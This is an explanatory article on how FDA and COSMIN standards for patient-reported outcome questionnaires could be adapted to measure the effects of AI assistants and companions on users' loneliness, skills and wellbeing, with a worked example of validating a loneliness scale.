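# Validated instruments for measuring how AI assistants affect user wellbeing

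## What is a patient-reported outcome, and what would be its counterpart for AI use?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational system built on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. People use assistants to draft letters, write software, study, look up symptoms and talk through their troubles. An AI companion is a system designed or mainly used for a relationship. Whether these systems leave people better or worse off depends partly on how those people feel, and a record of their clicks and messages is not enough to determine that.

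A drug may shrink a tumour but leave the patient exhausted, which a scan can't show. For decades, medical researchers have therefore asked patients about such effects using questionnaires tested beforehand, and regulators have set out when the answers may support a claim about a product. Studies of AI users could borrow these methods, although assistants differ from medicines in ways that limit how far the methods apply.

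### Why the patient has to answer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and the claims on their labels. Its guidance on the questionnaires used to support those claims, *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009), defines a patient-reported outcome (PRO) as any "report of the status of a patient's health condition" that the patient gives directly, "without interpretation of the patient's response by a clinician or anyone else". An interviewer may read out the questions, provided they record only the patient's answers.

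Fatigue shows why self-report matters. A blood test can detect anaemia, which often makes people tired, but two people with the same result may feel quite different. According to *The Effects of High- Versus Moderate-Intensity Exercise on Fatigue in Sarcoidosis*, several studies of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, looked for a bodily marker that tracks patients' fatigue after exercise and found none. Cancer researchers have linked fatigue to immune, metabolic and hormonal markers, but the review *Circadian disruption and cancer- and treatment-related symptoms* still treats self-report as the most appropriate measure because fatigue is inherently subjective. A marker is a good measure of felt tiredness if it agrees with what patients report. Where the two disagree, the marker may still reveal something about the disease, but it is no reason to tell patients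 that they are less tired than they feel.

Observers' ratings reflect patients' symptoms more closely than blood tests do, but they still miss a good deal. *Health care providers underestimate symptom intensities of cancer patients* (Laugsand, Sprangers and colleagues, 2010) compared symptom ratings from 1,933 patients in 11 European countries with those of the nurse or doctor who assessed them on the same day. Patients rated their fatigue as moderate or severe in 71% of cases, and professionals did so in 54%; for pain, the figures were 67% and 47%. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because patients described the past week and professionals the past 24 hours, and most pairs of ratings were at most one step apart on a four-step scale. But professionals rated a symptom at least two steps too low for about one patient in ten, and two steps too high for only about one in a hundred.

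Massobrio, Attianese and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors*, found a wider gap in routine care. Of 77 women taking these drugs to hold back their cancer, 67.5% reported fatigue that their physician had not recorded. Excluding mild cases, the figure was 48%. The physicians were writing ordinary medical notes and did not know the aim of the study, so the result does not separate symptoms they missed from symptoms they noticed but did not record.

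How much an observer misses depends on how visible the symptom is. *Discordance between clinician- and patient-reported outcomes during radiotherapy for brain metastases* reports agreement between clinicians and patients on an index where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.96 for vomiting and 0.94 for seizures, but only 0.39 for depression and 0.30 for worry. The effects that people hope for or fear from AI assistants, such as comfort, loneliness or anxiety, are like worry in being harder for an observer to see.

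### Four ways to measure how someone feels or functions

Patients' reports are one kind of clinical outcome assessment (COA), the FDA's term for any measure of how a patient feels or functions. The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025) distinguishes four kinds by the source of the score. The last column of the table adds a possible equivalent for AI use.

| Kind of assessment | Source of the score | Medical example | Possible equivalent in AI use |
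|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-reported | The patient | Intensity of itching | A user rates their own loneliness over the past week |
| Observer-reported | Someone who sees the patient in daily life, such as a parent | How often a child scratches | A partner counts the evenings a user spends with friends |
| Clinician-reported | A trained health professional | Severity of psoriasis on examination | A psychologist rates depression after an interview |
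| Performance | A standard task | Distance walked in six minutes | A student writes an essay without the assistant |

Which kind to use depends on what the researcher wants to know. Only the person who itches knows how strong the itch is, but a parent can count how often a child scratches. A parent who rates the strength of the itch is giving a proxy report, in which one person answers as if they were another. The FDA strongly discourages proxy reports, even for patients who cannot speak for themselves, and recommends recording visible behaviour instead. Behaviour can miss the symptom, though, because a child may itch without scratching. Similarly, a partner can report that a user has stopped going out, but can only guess how lonely the user feels.

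Answers collected on a phone or tablet are still patient-reported, as long as the patient chooses them.

### The basic terms

In *The COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments (COSMIN)*, Mokkink, Prinsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish what is measured (the outcome) from how it is measured (the instrument). An instrument includes a questionnaire, its instructions and scoring rules, and the evidence for how to interpret its scores.

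Suppose a company is testing a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, a disease of the joints, and wants to know whether it relieves fatigue. Each patient marks a line 100 millimetres long that runs from no fatigue at 0 to extreme fatigue at 100. (The FDA now prefers word or number scales to such lines, partly because nobody can administer a line over the telephone, but the line makes the arithmetic easy to follow.)

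The *concept of interest* is what the score should measure, in this case the intensity of tiredness over the past day. The *context of use* is the population, study design and purpose for which researchers will use the scores. Here that means adults with rheumatoid arthritis in a 12-week randomised trial, in which the company compares average scores on the drug and on a placebo.

*Content validity* is the degree to which the questions are relevant, complete and understood as intended for the concept, population and use they are meant for. Developers establish it largely by interviewing patients. If interviews revealed that people with arthritis count poor concentration as part of their fatigue, an item labelled "tiredness" might miss much of what troubles them. The FDA regards content validity as the foundation, and good results on the other properties do not make up for its absence.

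*Reliability* is how consistent scores are when the person has not changed. A patient who marks 60 for tiredness this week should mark close to 60 next week if the tiredness is steady. *Responsiveness* is how well the instrument detects a change in the concept it measures. If the drug eases the patient's tiredness, the mark should fall, perhaps to 45.

The *minimal important difference* (MID) is the smallest change in score that matters to people. The sarcoidosis study cites an MID of 10 millimetres for a fatigue line like this one in rheumatoid arthritis. A move from 60 to 57 falls short of that, even if the trial is large enough to make the difference statistically significant. To find the MID, researchers often compare scores with an *anchor*, an easily understood outside indicator of change, such as a patient's statement that they feel a little better.

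One complication is *response shift*, a change in a person's answers caused by a change in their standards, priorities or understanding of the concept. After a year of illness, a patient may rate their tiredness 45 when they once rated the same tiredness 60, because their idea of "extreme" has changed.

An instrument has these properties in a particular context of use, and the FDA weighs the evidence for that context when it decides whether a measure is fit for purpose. A fatigue scale that works for people with arthritis might need new interviews before researchers use it with programmers.

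### What wellbeing covers

Wellbeing is a much broader concept than fatigue, and researchers divide it into parts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises national statistics offices, splits subjective wellbeing into three components in its guidelines (OECD, 2025). Affect is how a person feels at a particular time, and people report it most accurately when asked about a short period, such as the past 24 hours. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life or some part of it. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries asked about life satisfaction in national household surveys. Eudaimonia is the sense that one is living well, which includes finding one's activities worthwhile and feeling competent and autonomous.

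One of these components can improve while another declines. A student who lets an assistant write every essay might have a pleasant term, rate life at the same 7 out of 10 as before, and finish the year feeling less capable. Researchers who measured only mood would conclude that the assistant had helped slightly.

The OECD also uses "well-being" more broadly, for everything that matters to people's lives, including income, safety and the state of the environment. An intermediate definition makes more sense for studies of AI users, in which wellbeing means how well a person's life is going by their own report, including feelings, satisfaction with life, and functioning such as relationships and competence. This definition leaves out air quality and household wealth because an assistant is unlikely to change them soon, but it includes relationships because AI companions may change them directly.

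The FDA considers "quality of life" too general and undefined for a claim about a medical product. Even to claim an improvement in health-related quality of life, which is narrower, a company would have to measure every domain that matters, show a general improvement, and show that no domain got worse. By that standard, evidence of better mood would let a developer claim that its assistant improves mood, but not yet that it improves wellbeing.

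The FDA's *Guidance for industry* (2006), the draft that preceded the 2009 document, distinguishes generic measures, which apply across many diseases, from measures for one condition or one type of treatment. A generic scale lets researchers compare very different groups, but a specific scale is more likely to include the relevant questions. Earlier trials of the drugs in the ovarian cancer study had mainly used questionnaires about overall quality of life or about ovarian cancer, which were not designed to detect these drugs' side effects. In the ovarian cancer study, Massobrio and colleagues asked about 12 symptoms associated with the drugs and left five blank spaces, in which a few patients wrote trouble concentrating, vertigo, and ringing in the ears or loss of hearing. For AI use, a question about life satisfaction is generic, while a question about whether one can still write a difficult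 email unaided is specific to the technology.

### A person's state, their opinion and their explanation

The counterpart of a PRO in AI use is a person's own report of a state that AI use may have changed. This is an analogy, since the FDA wrote its guidance only for claims about medical products. Answers to "How often did you feel lonely in the past week?" would qualify, as would answers to questions about sleep or confidence in one's own judgement. The questions need not mention AI. To find out whether AI use changed the answers, researchers need a suitable comparison, for example between people randomly assigned to use an assistant and people assigned to go without one.

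A user's report of their own wellbeing is different from their opinion of the product, though the two are easy to confuse. "How satisfied are you with the assistant?" measures the user's opinion of the software. The FDA's 2006 draft lists satisfaction with treatment as a separate concept from symptoms and functioning, and a patient can like a medicine that does little for them. Developers may be tempted to use satisfaction ratings as a measure of wellbeing because the ratings are inexpensive to collect and they already collect them in bulk.

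People can also report how the product affected them, for example by answering "Has the assistant made you less lonely?" This question is hard to answer because users have to remember how lonely they were before, compare that with now, and then estimate how lonely they would have been without the assistant. The FDA warns against asking patients to compare their current state with an earlier one, because how they feel when they answer affects what they remember. The last step is even harder, since nobody can observe the life they would have led otherwise. These reports are still useful because they can point to a harm that no researcher thought to ask about.

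A man might talk to an AI companion every night for three months, give it five stars, and say it has made him less lonely, yet score worse on a loneliness scale than when he began. All three answers may be honest. He may enjoy the conversations and remember the relief, but see less of his friends. Or his marriage may have ended in the second month, and he would be even lonelier without the companion. We can't tell which from his answers alone. A comparison group could show what usually happens to people like him, but not whether the companion helped him in particular.

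### How AI use differs from a treatment

Participants in a trial of an itch remedy all have itching, but users of a general-purpose assistant share no diagnosis, so it is unclear whom questionnaire developers should interview and what the questionnaire should ask about. Many users are also already doing well. If most users already score at the good end of a loneliness scale, the scale has little room to show a benefit, though it can still show a harm.

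A doctor prescribes the dose of a drug, but users of an AI assistant choose how much to use it, and their choice may depend on the state that researchers want to measure. For example, someone who can't sleep may talk to an assistant during the night, so heavy use and bad sleep would go together even if the assistant caused none of the sleeplessness. Randomly assigning access solves part of this problem, but people who receive access still decide how much to use the assistant.

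They also decide what to use it for, and one person may ask for help with a spreadsheet and with a bereavement on the same day. The FDA cautions that questions about activities most respondents never do bias a study towards finding no effect, and a questionnaire covering every use of an assistant would include many such questions. A researcher could instead specify a narrower context of use, such as adults who turn to an assistant for emotional support, and limit the conclusions to that group.

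A drug's composition stays the same throughout a trial, but developers may replace or adjust the model behind an AI assistant every few weeks. A 12-week study can therefore average results across several models and describe a product that is no longer available. Questionnaires remain useful after such changes more than the findings do, which is a reason to invest in good instruments.

Benefit and harm in the same person is the most familiar of these differences, since cancer drugs routinely cause both. The FDA advises measuring the two separately so that a benefit does not hide a harm. With most drugs, though, the benefit and the harm are different kinds of effect, as when a drug relieves pain but causes nausea. An AI companion might reduce loneliness tonight but increase it over a year, so the benefit and the harm would appear on the same scale at different times. To detect both, a study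 would need to measure loneliness at bedtime and again at the end of the year.

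## How do drug regulators decide that a questionnaire is good enough?

A drug sells better if its label can state that patients breathed more easily or itched less. Companies therefore have a reason to ask patients how they feel, and to ask in a way that favors the drug. In the United States, the label is the FDA-approved information doctors use to prescribe, and the law forbids companies from making it misleading. The FDA explained how it judges the questionnaires behind such claims in draft guidance in 2006 and final guidance in 2009.

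Under the FDA's 2009 guidance, a claim based on patients' answers needs the same amount and kind of evidence as any other claim, and it can't go beyond what the questionnaire measured. Broad claims often failed because a score for something as general as overall health can mix a drug's benefits with unforeseen side effects.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 directed the FDA to write further guidance on patients' experience. The agency planned four documents, covering whom to ask, what to ask, how to choose or build an instrument, and how to turn scores into a trial result. It finished the document on instruments in October 2025, more than three years after the draft. The document on trial results, which also covers how large a difference matters to patients, was still a draft in April 2026 (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026, *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program, and Patient-Focused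 Drug Development*). These documents are not binding, and companies may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

### From daily life to a trial result

A company that follows the FDA's October 2025 guidance starts with a *meaningful aspect of health*, some part of feeling or functioning in daily life that patients care about. It then names the *concept of interest*, which is what it will measure to learn about that aspect. Next it chooses an instrument, which produces a score. Finally it defines an *endpoint*, the exact quantity it will analyse to answer the trial's question, including when and how it takes the measurements.

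A company testing a drug for a disease that weakens the legs could ask directly about what patients care about, which is using their legs in daily life. But some patients climb stairs all day and others live on one floor, so the company might prefer to test everyone on the same course. The concept of interest would then be walking capacity, the score would be the number of metres a patient walks in six minutes, and the endpoint might be that distance six months after the trial began. The company would also have to show that a better score means patients use their legs better in daily life, because they could walk further on a flat corridor and still find stairs as hard as before.

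The choice of endpoint also affects how well a drug appears to work. Suppose patients rate a symptom from 0 to 3 every day. The company could analyse each patient's worst rating in the final week or the average for that week. A drug that prevents the occasional terrible day but changes little else would look more effective by the worst rating than by the average.

### Why no questionnaire is simply "validated"

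The FDA defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a questionnaire's scores for a particular use. The main American professional standards for psychological and educational testing set out this definition in 2014. Under it, a questionnaire cannot be validated once and for all, though researchers often describe questionnaires that way. Older texts, including the 2009 guidance, treated content validity as one of several types of validity. The FDA now treats these types as different sources of evidence for a single judgement.

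A loneliness scale might work very well for comparing regions in a national survey even if nobody knows whether it can detect changes in individuals over four weeks. The FDA generally prefers an existing instrument if it has already been used in the same context of use. If the context is new, the company has to explain why the old evidence still applies or collect more. Sometimes a round of interviews in the new population is enough.

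The agency asks for more evidence for the parts of the argument that are more in doubt. Hardly anyone would dispute that a question about the worst pain of the past day measures that pain, but a company that treats leg strength as a sign of how patients manage at home needs much more evidence. The agency may also consider the burden that collecting more evidence would place on patients and drug development, and what it considers sufficient may differ for a rare disease.

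### The eight components, applied to a claim about loneliness

The FDA divides the argument for an instrument into eight components, labelled A to H. A company may need fewer or more, depending on the case.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that four weeks with its AI assistant reduces loneliness in adults who live alone. It plans to give a randomly chosen half of the participants access and ask the rest to go without. It has found a ten-question loneliness scale that researchers built from interviews with adults before AI assistants existed. The questions ask, for example, how often people feel left out or have someone to talk to, without naming a period. Each answer is scored from 0 to 3, and a higher total means more loneliness. Published studies report that totals are stable over two weeks and higher among people who have sought help for loneliness.

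This scale is invented, but its evidence resembles what a researcher might hope to find for an established scale. The meaningful aspect and the concept of interest are both how often people feel lonely. The score is the total, from 0 to 30, and the endpoint is that score at week four, which the developer will compare between the two groups.

| Component | What the developer should support | How far the existing evidence goes |
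|---|---|---|
| A | Self-report is the right kind of measure | Far enough |
| B | The questions cover all the important parts of loneliness | Part of the way |
| C | Whoever gives the questionnaire does so properly | Far enough, if participants answer alone |
| D | Participants understand the questions as intended | Not to people who use AI assistants |
| E | The scoring method suits the concept | Part of the way |
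| F | Other influences do not distort the scores too much | Not far |
| G | Random error does not dominate the scores | Only to the original wording |
| H | Scores correspond to loneliness in daily life | Far enough |

Component A is easy to meet, since loneliness is a feeling and the FDA prefers self-report for feelings.

For component B, the developer has to show that the questions cover everything important about the concept, including its frequency, intensity or duration where these matter. For a concept close to daily experience, such as loneliness, most of this evidence should come from people who live with it. Researchers interview them or hold focus groups, and record every question they kept, changed or dropped. The old interviews covered what loneliness is like for adults in general, so researchers can't use them to find out whether people who live alone with an assistant feel less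 lonely during a conversation and lonelier when it ends. Questions about overall frequency would miss this pattern.

Component C matters when someone other than the respondent administers the questionnaire. The FDA then looks for a clear manual, trained staff and occasional checks on their work. Participants in this trial would answer alone on their phones, and studies generally find that moving from paper to a screen makes little difference. If the developer had the assistant ask the questions in conversation, the assistant might reword them, and some participants might be reluctant to tell it that they were still lonely.

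The gap under component D is more serious. To find out whether people understand a question, researchers hold *cognitive interviews*, in which respondents explain what they thought the question meant and how they reached their answer. The researchers compare these explanations with the intended meaning, which they wrote down beforehand. The interviews should include people with different levels of literacy and numeracy.

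Participants may differ on whether an AI assistant counts as "someone" in the question "How often do you have someone to talk to?" A participant who chats with the assistant every evening may answer "always", while another who uses it just as much may answer "never" because the assistant is not a person. If the first participant would have answered "never" before the trial, their loneliness score drops by three points, even if they feel no less lonely. This misreading would lower scores only in the group with access to the assistant, so it would look the same as the benefit the developer hopes to find. The existing interviews don't show how people would interpret the question in this situation, because none of the people interviewed had an assistant.

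Component E covers how researchers combine ten answers into one score. Under a *reflective* model, a single underlying state causes all the answers, so they should tend to rise and fall together. Under a *composite* model, the questions together define the concept, as washing, dressing and eating help to define basic daily activities. The answers need not rise and fall together, but the researchers must justify which questions they include and how much weight they give each one.

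A loneliness total would normally rest on the reflective model. If the assistant changed people's answers about having someone to talk to but not their answers to the other nine questions, that model would no longer fit the people with access, and the same total would mean different things for people with and without access. A pilot study could check for this. The developer also needs a rule for skipped questions. Filling a gap with the person's average answer can mislead when some questions describe much harder tasks than others. For example, a patient who can easily cross the bedroom may be unable to jog.

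Component F is the hardest for this claim. It covers anything besides loneliness that might affect the scores, such as differences in how age groups read a question, faulty memory, or boredom with a long questionnaire. The FDA recommends that questions specify a clear period, short enough for people to remember. The developer would probably add "in the past seven days", so that answers at week four don't cover time before the trial. But changing the period can in effect create a new measure, as in the FDA's example of going from one day to seven.

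Expectations are a bigger problem. In many drug trials a placebo hides who is receiving the drug, but people know whether they have been talking to an assistant. Those with access may report less loneliness because they expected to feel better, and those without may be disappointed. If a trial can't hide who is in which group, the FDA asks the company to assess how much expectations could affect the scores and to provide evidence that they won't unduly affect the results. The developer could offer the comparison group something else that people might expect to help, such as a weekly phone call from a volunteer, and ask everyone at the start how much they expect to benefit. These steps would reduce the doubt but not remove it, and earlier research on the scale couldn't remove it either, because the problem comes from the trial.

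To meet component G, researchers give the questionnaire twice to people whose loneliness has not changed, far enough apart that they are unlikely to remember their first answers. They usually report an *intraclass correlation coefficient*, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. A coefficient of 0.8 means that about a fifth of the variation is noise. Agreement among the ten questions in one sitting may not be enough on its own. The published two-week results are encouraging, but they apply to the wording that doesn't specify a time period, so the developer should repeat the test with the new wording.

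Component H connects the score to daily life, and this link is fairly clear when the questions ask directly about a feeling. The developer could add evidence that scores correlate with another loneliness measure about as strongly as it predicted, or that they differ between groups known to differ in loneliness. The FDA advises against forming such groups by splitting another scale at its median, because the cut-off is arbitrary and can vary from sample to sample. The existing comparison with people who sought help doesn't rely on such a split. The developer would need much more evidence to claim that users were less isolated, since a person can feel less lonely while seeing nobody.

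The developer could fill most of these gaps with interviews and a pilot study. It should do so before the main trial, because the FDA warns that a decisive trial may be too late to discover that an instrument does not work. The eight components would only justify treating the score as a measure of loneliness. To support the claim, the developer would still need a trial in which the scores differed, and a reason to think the difference was large enough to matter.

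### The evidence dossier

An appendix to the 2009 guidance listed what companies should submit about a questionnaire, and many companies asked for a newer version. The FDA's *Public Meeting Discussion Documents* (2025) includes a draft template, which the agency circulated for discussion only and presented at a workshop that September. Its main part is a table with a row for each component, in which the company summarises its evidence and links to the details. After the table, the company provides exact copies of the questionnaire as participants saw it, the history of each question, interview transcripts, and the reasons for missing answers.

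The draft also adds points that the October guidance does not list separately. Under scoring, for example, the company should show that scores are sensitive enough to reflect changes in the concept, partly by checking how many people already score at the top or bottom of the scale. The agency hopes that putting all of this in one place will let it send companies fewer requests for information and receive less material that it doesn't need. A reviewer would quickly notice how little rows D and F contained for the loneliness claim.

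### Qualification for reuse

The FDA normally reviews an instrument as part of one company's application for one drug. It also runs a qualification programme, in which it approves an instrument for a stated concept and context of use so that any company may rely on it. The developer submits a letter of intent, then a plan, then a full package of evidence. The agency aims to review these within 3, 6 and 10 months respectively.

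*Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* (Yang, Bousnina and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FDA had qualified only seven of the 86 instruments on its website in October 2024 and had rejected one at the final stage. Qualification took six years on average, and between 4.3 and 8.4 years where the dates are known. All seven instruments had entered the process before the 2016 Act formally established the programme, and the most recent was qualified in 2020. The agency missed its own deadlines for nearly half of the submissions. However, the average lengths of its three reviews add up to only a little over two years, so much of the remaining time probably goes into gathering evidence between stages.

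In early 2026, the FDA's *Qualified Clinical Outcome Assessments (COA)* still listed seven instruments, all patient-reported. Reasner and colleagues count 67 projects in the programme at the end of 2025, including 42 patient-reported measures. Developers sent eight letters of intent that year, down from 22 in 2020.

The entry closest to the concerns of AI researchers is a scale for symptoms of major depression. The FDA qualified it only for adults who have a clinical diagnosis, live outside hospital, have had a major depressive episode within the past six months, and score above 18 on a standard depression rating. A developer could not cite that approval for a study of lonely but otherwise healthy users.

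Qualification also brings limited benefits. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work for the drug company Genentech, found that the FDA's letters approved the seven qualified instruments only for exploratory use and called for more work on their measurement properties. Three of the seven had contributed to the review of 11 medicines, never as the main endpoint, and only a heart failure questionnaire appeared on any drug labels. An unqualified questionnaire about breathing problems appears on the labels of three lung drugs whose trials also included a qualified one. A company can therefore satisfy the FDA without using the qualification programme, but the evidence often stays tied to that company's drug, and others can't build on it.

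### The European approach

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, is more open to broad claims than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *A review of patient-reported outcomes used for regulatory approval*, which covers cancer drugs from 2017 to 2020, reports that the EMA regards health-related quality of life as useful information beyond efficacy and safety. In that review, 17.2% of approved uses came with a claim based on patients' reports. Of those claims, 86% mentioned a broad concept such as quality of life or global health, and 45% mentioned symptoms. The FDA more often accepts claims about symptoms, and it considers the broad concepts unreliable for labels because age, culture and other illnesses affect them. The European labels give some support for that caution, because they have no uniform definition of quality of life and about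 half of the claims rested on results that showed no clinically significant difference between the groups.

### Are the standards too demanding?

Critics complain that the process takes years and seldom leads to a label claim. *New Drug and Biologics Approvals in 2019* cites earlier counts in which 24.1% of new US drugs approved from 2006 to 2010 had a label claim based on patients' reports, compared with 16.5% of those approved from 2011 to 2015. The figure for 2019 was almost 40%, but that covers only one year and a small number of drugs. The rate was lower for rare-disease drugs. *Low rates of patient-reported outcome claims for orphan drugs* lists 16 products with such claims among 178 that the FDA approved from 2012 to 2016.

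These averages hide large differences between diseases. *Patient-reported outcomes labeling for oncology drugs* cites a count for 2016 to 2020 that found claims on 50.0% of labels for diseases where researchers depend on patients' reports to judge whether a treatment works, and on 9.7% of other labels. For cancer drugs, the figure was 3.2%. Another review of roughly the same years found claims on no more than 17% of labels in any field of medicine, so the results depend heavily on what researchers count.

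Strict rules for questionnaires are only part of the reason some drug labels omit patient-reported outcomes. Many cancer trials have no comparison group, or let patients know which drug they are taking. *Cancer Patient Reported Outcomes Find Fertile Ground in GVHD, Myelofibrosis Labeling*, from the trade publication Pink Sheet, identifies the resulting risk of bias as a problem. Pink Sheet's *Missing Data Hinders Inclusion Of Patient Experience In Drug Labeling* reports that FDA staff have also pointed to missing data. A simpler route to approval for questionnaires would fix neither problem. Studies of AI users can have both, since participants know whether they have access to the assistant and some will stop answering.

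Another good reply to the complaint about cost is that weak instruments are expensive too, because trials that use them need more participants. Suppose an assistant reduces loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations, a modest effect. With an error-free scale, a trial would need about 180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If half of the variation in scores were random error, the measured effect would shrink to about 0.21 standard deviations, and the trial would need about 360 people in each group. With only 180 in each group, it would have roughly an even chance of missing the benefit, or a harm of the same size.

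A misunderstood question can make an effect appear where there is none, whereas random error mostly hides effects. The developer in the example could enrol thousands of people, find a clear drop in scores, and advertise a reduction in loneliness when participants had only changed whom they counted as "someone to talk to". A few dozen interviews before the trial might have revealed the problem at a small fraction of the trial's cost.

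The complaint about delay is fairer, but it applies mainly to qualification. Six years is a long time even for drugs, and an AI developer will have replaced its models many times by then. But developers don't need a regulator's approval to interview users, repeat a questionnaire after two weeks or publish the results. The FDA encourages drug companies to build new instruments together and share them, and AI companies could do the same.

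## Do existing questionnaires cover what AI use changes?

A developer can ask thousands of people clear questions, get consistent answers and still miss the main effect of its product because no question covered it. This risk is high for researchers who study AI users, because they often use wellbeing scales that predate AI assistants and have built most of the newer AI scales from questionnaires about addiction to phones, games and social media.

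### How researchers find out what to ask

Medical researchers usually begin developing a questionnaire with open interviews (*concept elicitation*), in which they ask people about their daily lives before mentioning any particular effect. To learn how AI assistants affect judgement at work, an interviewer might say, "Tell me about the last difficult decision you made," rather than ask, "Has AI weakened your judgement?", which would suggest the answer.

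The researchers label each passage of the transcripts with the concept it expresses, and they keep interviewing until they reach *saturation*, the point where new interviews add nothing important. If the first five interviews produce twelve concepts, the next five produce three and the next ten produce none, they can reasonably stop.

COSMIN, the group that sets standards for health questionnaires, asked 159 experts from 21 countries what a sound study of content validity requires (Terwee, Prinsen and colleagues, 2018, *COSMIN methodology for evaluating the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures*). The panel could not agree on a minimum number of early interviews, since many members thought it mattered more to reach saturation, the point at which further interviews bring up nothing new. The panel agreed that, for a study to get the top rating, two researchers should independently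 label at least half of the interview material.

Researchers then write the questions, preferably in the interviewees' own words. Suppose several people say they no longer know what they think until they have asked the assistant. A draft question might be "In the past seven days, how often did you form your own opinion before asking the assistant?"

Researchers then test the draft question in cognitive interviews. One person might count a vague hunch as an opinion, while another counts only a written draft. Someone who uses the assistant only to check spelling might answer "never" and be scored as dependent despite being very independent. The researchers would then have to rewrite the question and test it on new people.

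The COSMIN panel settled on ten criteria for the finished questionnaire. Five concern relevance, one comprehensiveness and four comprehensibility. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Part | Criterion | How a questionnaire for AI users could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The questions suit the concept | A dependence scale asks about fear of losing one's job to AI |
| Relevance | They suit the population | It asks retired people about coursework |
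| Relevance | They suit the context of use | It asks people without an assistant how they feel when the assistant is offline |
| Relevance | The answer options are appropriate | It offers only "yes" and "no" for a feeling that comes in degrees |
| Relevance | The recall period is appropriate | It asks people to average their mood over a year |
| Comprehensiveness | No key concept is missing | It covers mood and company but leaves out skills |
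| Comprehensibility | People understand the instructions | They can't tell whether "AI" includes summaries in a search engine |
| Comprehensibility | People understand the questions and answer options as intended | Some count the assistant as "someone to talk to" |
| Comprehensibility | The wording is appropriate | One question asks about two things at once |
| Comprehensibility | The answer options match the question | A "how often" question offers "agree" and "disagree" |

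It is debatable whether researchers can rely on such a checklist. Its criteria rest on expert agreement, with a threshold of 67%, and nobody has shown that questionnaires that meet them work better. COSMIN invited many people who had used its earlier checklist, and about four in five participants had used it. Participation fell from 158 people in the first round to 69 in the last. The steering committee later overruled the panel on a few points, deciding, for example, that very large collections of questions must also be comprehensive. COSMIN also gives a study the lowest grade it received on any standard, so an otherwise careful study can get a low grade because of one weakness.

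Terwee and colleagues defend the grading rule by arguing that the good parts of a study can't make up for the poor ones. They also say that the method is guidance, not a "cookbook", that two reviewers should rate each questionnaire independently, and that the rating system needs more testing. This is a fair defence of a modest use of the checklist. The checklist is useful for finding missing steps, such as never having users explain the questions back to the developers. It is much less useful for detecting interviews with the wrong people or about the wrong subject, a problem that several of the AI scales have.

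### What users say AI changes

The largest collection of interviews with AI users comes from Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude. In one week of December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked a fixed set of questions about what people wanted from AI, whether they had got any of it, and what they feared, and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Anthropic had earlier tried the interviewer on 1,250 professionals.

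Claude also sorted the transcripts. It found five areas in which people described both a benefit and a related harm.

| Area | Benefit | Share of people | Harm | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Saving time | 50% | Losing time, or getting busier | 18% |
| Learning | Learning more | 33% | Losing the ability to think for oneself | 17% |
| Decisions | Deciding better | 22% | Being misled by errors | 37% |
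| Money | Earning more or starting a business | 28% | Losing work to AI | 18% |
| Emotions | Finding support | 16% | Becoming emotionally dependent | 12% |

People often began by talking about productivity, then turned to something else when the interviewer asked why it mattered. An office worker in Colombia finished work early enough to cook with their mother. A South Korean user confided in Claude instead of a friend during a difficult period and lost the friend. A lawyer in Israel saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them alone. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

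People were more likely to report benefits from experience than harms. Of those who mentioned learning, 91% had already gained from it, while 46% of those who worried about losing the ability to think had seen this happen, in themselves or in others. Teachers were among the most likely to have seen this loss, presumably in their students.

These interviews are a useful source for writing a questionnaire, but they can't replace concept elicitation. Anthropic asked about people's hopes and fears for AI, whereas a wellbeing study would have asked what had changed in their lives. Everyone interviewed was still using Claude, so the sample excludes people who quit because it made them miserable. Claude also conducted the interviews, so some participants may have softened their criticism out of politeness.

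The categories are also too broad to write questions from. "Wellbeing and dependency", a worry for 11% of people, covers isolation, compulsive use and preferring AI companions to humans, which would each need separate questions. The percentages are a limited guide to what to include, because a questionnaire may need to cover a rare but severe harm. A developer could take a list of topics from the 81,000 interviews, then explore each topic in a few dozen conversations, including some with former users.

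### What the general scales leave out

Four general instruments are common candidates for studies of AI users. The three-question version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 asks how much of the past two weeks people felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested, and found their days interesting.

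The short Warwick-Edinburgh scale has seven statements about the same period. They cover feeling optimistic, useful, relaxed and close to other people, as well as dealing with problems, thinking clearly and making up one's own mind. The Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving has 54 statements in 18 groups of three, and researchers can use some groups without the rest. Its topics include support, belonging, learning, skills, accomplishment and control over one's life.

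The next table compares the content of these scales with what users told Anthropic.

| What AI may change | UCLA, 3 questions | WHO-5 | Warwick-Edinburgh, 7 statements | Inventory of Thriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood and strain | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feeling close to others | Yes | No | One statement | Yes |
| Time spent with others | No | No | No | Not directly |
| Learning and competence | No | No | Partly, through dealing with problems | Yes, but not competence without AI |
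| Independent judgement | No | No | One statement | Only freedom from other people's control |

The WHO-5 would probably detect relief from overwork, but a user could lose skills and friends without changing any answer. The Warwick-Edinburgh scale covers more of what AI use changes because it includes a statement about making up one's own mind, but AI use may have made that statement ambiguous. Someone who asks an assistant which job to take and accepts its advice within a minute could honestly report that making up their mind has become easier. The scale would then record a loss of independent judgement as a gain. Only cognitive interviews with AI users could show how often people read the statement that way.

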